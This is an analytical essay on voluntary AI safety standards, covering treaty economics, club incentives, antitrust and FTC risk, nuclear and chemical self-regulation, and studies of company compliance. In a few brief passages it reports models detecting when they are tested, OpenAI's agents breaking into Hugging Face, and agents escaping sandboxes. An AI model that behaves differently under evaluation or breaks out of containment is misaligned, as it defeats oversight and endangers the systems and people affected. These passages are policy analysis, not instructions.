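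The Montreal Protocol is Barrett's main example of a treaty that achieved all three. It required both rich and poor countries to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and rich countries paid the compliance costs of poorer ones. Downs and colleagues, writing in 1996, were less impressed because most of the reductions they examined came before ratification. Barrett could also count later changes, including a 2007 agreement to speed up the phase-out of another group of chemicals. A treaty that adds little to the baseline at first may add much more after its members revise it.

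In his article on the international commons, Barrett thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty can be the better choice, especially when the total cost of solving the problem falls as more countries take part. He points out that free riding can persist even when every country joins, because all of them may agree to do too little. But stricter obligations would need harsher punishments, which members might be unwilling to carry out because punishing others is costly for them too. *Consensus Treaties* (Barrett, 2002) develops this into a formal theory. If countries are slightly less narrowly rational than economic models usually assume, they will often do better with the best treaty that all of them will join than with a "narrow but deep" one.

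Spreading a reduction in risk across more developers can save money. Suppose the cost of a cut is proportional to the developer's original risk and to the square of the percentage cut, so halving a risk costs 25 times as much as reducing it by a tenth. On an arbitrary scale, H costs 13.75 units and removes 27.5 points of risk. If all five developers each cut their risk by 27.5 per cent, the same total reduction would cost only 7.6 units. L costs 1 unit and removes 10 points. L therefore removes 10 points per unit of cost and H removes 2, so Karnofsky's test would favour L even though H removes far more risk.

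But C, D and E might refuse a 27.5 per cent cut, which would rule out the cheapest arrangement. Stavins and Barrett, in *Increasing Participation and Compliance in International Climate Change Agreements*, found a similar problem with proposed climate treaties. The designs that would have reduced emissions most cheaply were unlikely to attract much participation and compliance, while the ones countries would probably carry out were poor value for money.

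### Can anyone measure the total?

The main objection to judging standards this way is that nobody knows the numbers the formula needs. Experts can estimate some risks, but not in a form it can use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale. Even if these judgements are right, nobody can use them to work out how much of the risk comes from individual developers such as Meta or Google.

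The effect of a rule is just as hard to estimate. In 2024 *From Principles to Rules* described AI research as "still far from a rigorous science of evaluations", and the interim International Scientific Report called for more work on whether adhering to given thresholds keeps risk acceptable. Measurement has since become harder in at least one way, because recent models can detect when someone is testing them.

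People who favour the total-risk approach can reply that rough ranges are sometimes enough to choose between two standards. Suppose we know only that A and B together carry between 35 and 75 points of risk, and that H cuts their risk by 30 to 60 per cent. In the worst case, H removes 10.5 points before leakage, still slightly more than L's 10.

Numerical estimates don't help if they assume the wrong form of harm. If thieves will steal from C instead, no estimate of A's share of the risk can justify H. The form is often easier to work out than the numbers, because it depends on practical questions such as whether an attacker can switch to another model.

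In practice, simpler measures have to substitute for total risk reduced, and the best choice depends on the danger. For harms that add up, it is reasonable to use the members' share of users or computing power, alongside a judgement of how much difference the rule makes. For theft, it makes more sense to ask which developers with capable models are missing. Where weak safeguards stop nobody, the strength of the rule is the first thing to check. A count of signatories is rarely the best measure, though it is the hardest to manipulate. By contrast, a company can claim that it has halved its risk when the true reduction is 5 per cent, and outsiders may be unable to disprove it.

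The approach also makes it easier for a developer to use its rivals as an excuse, since under a weakest-link rule its own safeguards seem to achieve nothing. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) raises a related concern that the way OpenAI's safety framework accounts for rivals' conduct could make the company more willing to release dangerous capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the leading developers' responsibility. It is therefore safer for outsiders to use the calculation to compare two standards than for a developer to use it to decide whether to keep its own safeguards.

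## Why developers join and how strict a standard can be before they leave

The comparison between standards L and H assumed that A and B would accept the strict one and that C, D and E would not. In practice, a developer's decision to join depends on money, politics and law as well as on the standard itself.

### The decision to join

A developer that considers only its own interest will accept a standard when:

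club benefits + penalty for staying out ≥ cost of the rule

Suppose a rule on outside testing would cost a developer $10 million more than it already spends, and membership would bring it $6 million in extra profit. The developer refuses to join because it would lose $4 million. A large customer then announces that it will buy only from members, so staying out would cost the developer $5 million. Joining is now worth $11 million, which is more than the $10 million cost, so the developer accepts the same rule.

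That $11 million is also the most the standard can cost before this developer refuses it. Other developers will have different limits. One that sells to banks and hospitals might gain a lot from a safety label, while one that gives its models away has fewer customers to impress. Their costs will also differ because they start from different baselines.

A developer that has already joined will usually accept a stricter standard than one still deciding whether to join. If it leaves, it loses the $6 million benefit, incurs the $5 million penalty and may get bad publicity, which might cost another $4 million. It will therefore stay until the rule costs more than $15 million. This seems to favour starting with a mild standard and tightening it later, but a developer that expects this may refuse to sign even the mild version.

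### The decision to comply

Suppose a member would save the full $10 million by secretly skipping the tests, but getting caught would cost it $30 million in lost contracts and legal trouble. The expected cost of cheating is then greater than the saving only if the chance of getting caught is above one third.

A developer that plans to cheat doesn't count the full burden of complying with the rule when it decides whether to sign. The table shows what the developer in the example would do at three levels of verification.

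| Chance of detection | Expected cost of cheating | With no penalty for staying out | With a $5 million penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 million | Joins and cheats | Joins and cheats |
| 25% | $7.5 million | Stays out | Joins and cheats |
| 50% | $15 million | Stays out | Joins and complies |

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the developer signs and cheats, because it gains $6 million by signing and expects to lose only $3 million by cheating. At 50 per cent, its promise to comply would be believable, but without a penalty for staying out it doesn't sign. The standard then loses only a member that was breaking the rule, though a count of signatures would suggest that verification had done damage. At 25 per cent, a penalty for staying out leads the developer to sign and then cheat, so governments that press companies to sign should also care about how well anyone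 checks compliance.

Verification can deter honest developers too. Auditors take up staff time, see trade secrets and may record failings that later come up in a lawsuit. If this adds $2 million to the cost, the developer with an $11 million limit refuses, even if it never meant to cheat. But customers may pay more for a promise that somebody has checked. If verification raised the benefit of membership from $6 million to $9 million, the developer would join. In environmental treaties, monitoring did not reduce participation.

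### Environmental programmes as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) applies the economic theory of club benefits to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to do more for the environment than the law requires. Some companies would pay to run cleaner plants if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it. Some of those people would like to reward them but can't tell which companies are clean.

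A trusted programme gives its members a brand that only they can use, and one member's use of it doesn't limit the others'. Members alone get credit for benefits that everyone shares, such as the cleaner air from an environmental programme. A company could also advertise its efforts on its own, but outsiders have more reason to believe a programme, because its rules are harder to change than one company's policy.

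Potoski and Prakash expect stricter requirements to make the brand more valuable but to reduce the number of companies willing to join. More members make the brand better known up to a point, but if every company belongs, it no longer identifies the cleaner ones. The reward for joining then shrinks, though a penalty for refusing may remain. For example, investors might punish a chemical company for staying out of a programme without rewarding the companies that join. An AI standard that nearly every frontier developer had signed could work the same way, since a developer would then stand out only by refusing to sign.

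Companies fear that a standard's organisers will tighten the rules once it is hard to leave, while their customers fear that the organisers will quietly weaken the rules once the brand is trusted. Requiring a large majority for any change would reassure both groups, but it would also make an AI standard that started out mild very hard to tighten.

Programmes can use outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions to stop members from breaking the rules. Potoski and Prakash call these tools "swords". They also describe scholars who put more weight on professional norms, and others who point out that small companies may break rules because they lack the staff or knowledge to follow them. A start-up that doesn't know how to test for biological risks, for example, needs help more than a fine.

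Customers may also fail to reward members. Many people tell pollsters that they will reward green companies but then don't. Organic food has sold better than most green products, and Potoski and Prakash point out that it offers buyers a personal benefit, health. AI customers probably behave similarly. A business will pay much more readily for an agent that doesn't delete its files than for safeguards that protect strangers.

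Larger rewards don't necessarily attract more members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash studied programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that those offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to how agencies design the programmes, since an agency that offers something valuable is likely to demand more in return.

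Potoski and Prakash want researchers to measure how quickly membership falls as obligations get stricter. The six AI agreements are too few for that.

### What could persuade AI developers to join

Governments can reward members without passing a law. The EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to reduce their toxic emissions, promised participants no special treatment, but a study that Potoski and Prakash cite found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8 per cent for other companies. Fewer inspections benefit members but also make it easier for them to cheat.

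Developers also can't rely on joining to win favour with every official who matters to them. The White House wanted Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards, but Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the developers' safety campaign as a "moat" to keep out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*.

Procurement may be a steadier incentive. The US car industry requires its main suppliers, many of them abroad, to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A government department or a large bank could likewise buy AI only from developers that have joined a safety standard. This works if the buyer can do without AI from developers that haven't joined. An agency that believes one of them has the best model will be tempted to make an exception.

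An insurer could charge members less if following the standard reduced claims, and it would then have a financial reason to check that they followed it. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has a very short loss record. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer would agree to cover, so the discount would mostly reflect ordinary accidents.

Liability already gives developers a reason to be careful, as David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic face huge product-liability claims if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. He is probably right about ordinary attacks, but the threat of liability is weaker for the worst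 disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Even when liability encourages precautions, it gives a developer a reason to join a standard only if membership improves its position in court, for example because a judge accepts membership as evidence of reasonable care.

Members could also share warnings about threats. Suppose one member discovers that AI agents can escape from a sandbox program used across the industry. If it warns only the other members, outsiders have a strong reason to join, but their customers remain exposed until they do. Sending urgent warnings to everyone and keeping only the detailed technical analysis for members would be safer, but it would make membership less valuable.

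### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Publicly signing a standard creates a legal risk. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A developer that advertises an outside audit of every model and then skips some of the audits could be breaking the law. This risk makes getting caught more expensive, so a lower chance of detection is enough to make members comply. If legal action raised the cost in the earlier example from $30 million to $50 million, the chance of detection needed would fall from one third to one fifth.

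The threat is modest at first because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

The same threat makes precise promises more expensive than vague ones. Suppose a developer would earn $6 million in goodwill from either kind. A precise promise, such as giving outside evaluators 20 working days with every new model, might carry a 10 per cent risk of an accidental breach that would cost $20 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. A statement that the developer believes in outside evaluation carries almost no risk, so the developer's lawyers would probably recommend that instead.

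The White House Accord's noncommittal wording, which the article in Homeland Security Newswire criticised, carries little of this risk. There is no public evidence that the companies chose that wording because they feared the FTC. They may have been unable to agree on anything firmer.

Vague wording would be less attractive if customers gave less credit for it, or if the law punished careless conduct whatever a company had promised. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues in *Slippery slop* that the law already punishes such conduct. She points to product liability and the basic duty not to act negligently or recklessly, and adds that consumer protection law can apply when a business injures people by failing to take adequate precautions. AI Central reported that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they disclosed incidents and contained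 their agents.

### Joint limits and competition law

Competition law may deter developers from making strict promises together. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts weigh the benefits of most collaborations against the harm to competition, but they treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output.

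A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Holland & Knight advises that the form of an agreement matters a great deal. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables are in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down.

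Much of what an AI safety standard might contain therefore carries fairly low legal risk. A developer can let outside evaluators work inside the company without any agreement with its rivals. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) describes a precedent for sharing warnings, a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that sharing information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. The legal risk is greatest for rules that restrain development itself, such as a shared limit on the computing power used in training, or a safety test that a model must pass before its developer can continue. These could also be some of the most protective rules, so competition law tends to push joint standards towards milder ones.

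Developers that agree to slow down may face legal challenges. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic and those three companies in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

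The plaintiffs object to an agreement among rivals, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reported. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A few supportive posts on one day seem like weak evidence of an agreement, though the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers. But even a weak case is expensive to defend, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can usually recover three times their losses.

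Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, later said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Both companies may be right, because the talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate limits on development.

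Sacks rejects the idea of a waiver. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic has since done this on a small scale. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is some evidence for Sacks's view, but it doesn't show that one company could hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

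Other critics, including lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology firms, suspect that a waiver would help the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez wrote that nobody disputed the need for rules and that the disagreement was about who writes them. Two months later Cohere signed the Paris Call, which governments had helped to write.

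Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much smaller exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not obviously protect a joint limit on training. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the White House Accord might already work as a waiver, because it commits the signatories to regular meetings on safety standards. The Accord might discourage federal officials from bringing a case, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

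The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection to joint research and to standards bodies that notify the government. Courts must weigh the benefits of their work, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. For standards bodies, though, the Act protects only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it.

### Self-regulation in nuclear power and finance

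American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others.

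Nuclear plant operators care about one another's safety because a serious accident at one plant would hurt them all. It could turn the public against every nuclear plant, and federal law requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damages from one operator's accident exceed its insurance. The industry's mutual insurer also considers grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant reinforces both pressures.

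The regulator's power mattered a great deal at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a harsh assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

Brokers have much less choice about joining FINRA. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A broker that stayed out would lose almost all its business, so FINRA can impose expensive rules without losing many members. It can also fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules, and this supervision does a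 lot to protect those rules from antitrust suits.

SAFA is modelled on FINRA but would have no such law or government overseer behind it. A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could stay out and continue to sell its models, and a member facing expulsion could leave first. SAFA could not require an outsider to hand over documents. If it found a developer dangerously careless, it could not rely on a US agency to close the developer down, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom, because no US agency licenses frontier models.

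It would also lack much of what makes INPO work. AI developers don't have to pay for one another's accidents, and no mutual insurer adjusts their premiums based on their safety grades. In 1979 most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could discuss an embarrassing fault without helping a competitor, but AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers.

Members of a voluntary code could sign contracts agreeing to pay fines or admit inspectors without notice, and courts could enforce those contracts. Brookings therefore goes slightly too far when it objects that a voluntary code, by definition, has no enforcement. But the organisation running the code might hesitate to use its powers against members that fund it. Demis Hassabis, whose proposal led to SAFA, expects most of the money for such a body to come from the industry. If SAFA's three founders each paid a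 third of its budget, expelling one would cost it a third of its income.

Contracts also don't bind developers that refuse to sign them. In a September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called regulation the most effective way to slow development because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In a second essay in November, he proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. According to Hot Air's summary, the government could then block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk was unacceptable. If SAFA were licensed and the government could enforce its results in this way, it would be much closer to FINRA, and developers could no longer refuse its tests.

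## Whether companies do what they have signed

A developer that expects nobody to check can get the benefits of signing a standard without changing its behaviour. Researchers have studied what companies did after accepting the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, but they relied mostly on what the companies published. Older industries offer better evidence on harm. In the American chemical industry, for example, researchers could compare pollution from companies inside and outside a voluntary programme.

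### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that accepted the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers scored each company separately, using only what it had published by 31 December 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

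The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that joined that September averaged about 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. The detailed scores support this. The six early signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37, below the September group's average. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to matter more than signing early. Some later signatories hardly train models, so a promise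 to protect model weights made little sense for them.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. However, half of them made no models that generate sound or images, and most of those received a full score because they had nothing to mark. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies would probably do that anyway to attract customers.

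The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 23 per cent, apparently because Palantir has full marks in one of its tables and none in the text.) These zeros are hard to interpret, because a company with excellent security may not want to reveal the details to thieves. The low average of 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is more worrying. A company has no reason to keep such a reward secret, because people need to know about it to claim it.

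The scores could be too low for companies that kept their promises privately, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. They could also be too high. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The scores measure what a company can publicly show it has done, but not how much of that it would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed.

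### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Each company's Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, September 2024) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs and that 13 more companies had signalled that they would meet the deadline. With the five new frameworks that Wildeford listed at the Paris summit, at least eight of the original 16 signatories had published one.

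*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were twelve frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts twelve, but its figure is for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, so it doesn't show how many met the deadline.

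A promise to publish a document is easy to keep, but the document's content matters more. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The comparison is harsh because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

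The companies had most to learn from one another about governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best governance practices of the others would raise its score in that area to 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Only Anthropic, for instance, described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough, so technical uncertainty is a poor excuse for not doing it.

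All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, although the Seoul text had asked them for clear thresholds. Many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most also gave themselves discretion over important decisions, for example by writing that they "may consider" a pause. Commitments worded this way are hard to break, as are the White House Accord's statements of belief.

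Stelling and colleagues point out that their scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. A developer's score doesn't show how closely it follows its framework, whether that framework is strong or weak.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the results with those in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

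| Company | Accepted the Seoul commitments | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not graded | 0.33 |

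Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. The small declines among the top scorers mean little, especially since the indicators changed between editions, but xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half their score. Future of Life Institute reviewers gave no company higher than a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the control of very powerful future systems.

Signing a standard does not reliably predict these grades. Mistral AI came last although it had accepted the Seoul commitments and later the Paris Call, while Meta came fourth although it had refused the EU Code and stayed out of the Paris Call. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish full safety frameworks, as both had promised to do by February 2025.

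The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. Studies of compliance can miss such changes. If a company rewrites a promise shortly before it would have to keep it, a researcher who checks its conduct against the current text will find no breach.

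None of these assessments measures how much harm a company prevented. The index gave OpenAI the best result for assessing risks, using evidence up to early June. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade could still be right, since it was only a C+ and other developers might have done worse. But a company can test its models widely, describe the tests well and still fail to contain an agent. Researchers would need comparable records from every developer, including those that had signed nothing, to find out whether a standard prevents such failures.

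### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies have had to keep records of that kind since 1987, when the Environmental Protection Agency began collecting reports of each plant's toxic emissions. Researchers can use the reports to study Responsible Care, a programme that the industry's main trade association created in 1989. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent.

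Every company in the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices. A member had to work continuously at reducing its pollution, for example, but could decide for itself how large the reductions should be. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it never had.

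King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given line of business. A plant that emitted more than expected was dirtier than its peers, even if its total emissions were small. This let them compare a large paint factory with a small fertiliser plant reasonably fairly.

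Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known or heavily dependent on chemicals, and therefore had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. Members then cleaned up their plants more slowly than non-members did.

King and Lenox did not conclude that the programme made companies worse, but they were more confident that membership had not led companies to improve faster. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies mostly on data from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

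The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than they had before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, the programme did some good, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure.

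### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Members of a voluntary programme choose to join, so they may already differ from other companies in ways that affect the results. This selection problem can make a programme look better or worse than it is.

In an invented example, plants inside a programme cut their pollution from 100 tonnes to 80, while plants outside it go from 60 to 54. The members are still dirtier, so comparing final levels would make the programme look useless, even though members made the larger cut, 20 per cent against 10. But dirty plants often have cheap improvements left to make, so the members might have cut 20 per cent anyway, in which case the programme achieved nothing. If they would otherwise have cut only 5 per cent, it achieved more than either comparison suggests.

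Companies that accepted the Seoul commitments scored higher on the AI Safety Index in July 2026, but the commitments may not be the reason. The seven signatories averaged 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had been the first to publish frameworks and would probably have scored well without Seoul. The other four averaged only 0.80. The remaining gap could easily have nothing to do with signing, since there are so few companies and both non-signatories are based in China, under different laws.

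In Responsible Care, by contrast, dirtier companies were more likely to join. One reason may be that, after an accident, a company could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart. Critics of weak AI standards worry about a similar false assurance.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes the problem of who joins from that of how members behave afterwards. He draws partly on a comparison of four trade-association programmes that he and Jennifer Nash published the year before. The threat of expulsion could help with both problems, but only if companies believe it. A member that expects to be expelled for breaking the rules has a reason to keep them, and a company that never intended to keep them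 has less reason to join. Responsible Care's written rules allowed expulsion for years, but it never expelled anyone in that time, so a company with something to hide could join without much fear.

Nash also observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. AI developers are now in much the same position. An association with a reputation problem can solve it by making the industry safer or by improving only public opinion, and the second may cost less.

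### What outside certification added

Responsible Care eventually got outside auditors. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report according to which his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. He lists impartial evaluation among the features of programmes that work, along with outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

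According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), the association announced the change in 2002 and introduced it in 2005. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Independent, accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and some of its plants.

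This allowed researchers to compare members before and after the audits began, and to check whether non-members changed in the same way over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) makes this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It also tries to correct for selection, using factors that influence whether a company joins but shouldn't otherwise affect its emissions. On average, it finds no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions.

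In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were, using a sample of 1,136 plants over the same years.

Accidents are closer than routine pollution to what people fear from AI, but they are harder to study because they are rare. If audits reduced a plant's yearly chance of an accident from 2 to 1.5 per cent, researchers with a combined 1,500 years of plant records from after the audits began would expect about 23 accidents instead of 30. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the result for accidents is weaker evidence against audits than the result for emissions.

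One plausible reason the audits achieved so little is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring its progress, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and tidy records could therefore pass. Audits under the White House Accord have the same weakness. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such audits may make little difference to safety, even if every signatory hires an honest auditor.

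Another possible reason is that the law had come to require much of what the programme did. The 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues reports that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Non-members had to follow those rules too, so certification could add less.

The record is more encouraging for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits of management systems. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies the most systematic, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006). Both followed certified and uncertified plants over time and found that the certified plants reduced their pollution more. A third study, led by King, found no such improvement in emissions. Some early surveys were very positive, but they often relied on managers to judge a programme the managers had chosen themselves.

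ISO 14001 seems to have worked better than Responsible Care, which is puzzling because Responsible Care modelled its certification on it. Selection might explain part of the difference. A plant that seeks an ISO certificate may have managers who already want to clean up, and statistical corrections can't always remove that influence. Members of the chemical association had to accept audits to stay in, whether they cared about them or not. If so, audits may work less well on reluctant companies than on willing ones, even though AI standards need audits most for the reluctant ones.

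### Applying the record to a few large developers

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is often cited as a warning against standards without sanctions. The best-known contrast is with the nuclear industry's INPO, which had a regulator behind it. King and Lenox report the political scientist Joseph Rees's view that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But nuclear operators were fewer and faced less competition, so the comparison can't establish that sanctions made the difference. Adding auditors to Responsible Care without a credible threat of expulsion had no visible effect on emissions, which suggests that auditing alone isn't enough.

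Auditing results as well as procedures would make sense for AI. An auditor could check that a developer has a security policy, and also try to steal a model's weights or test whether an agent can escape from its sandbox. Failing such a test is also much easier to punish than a vague lapse in management.

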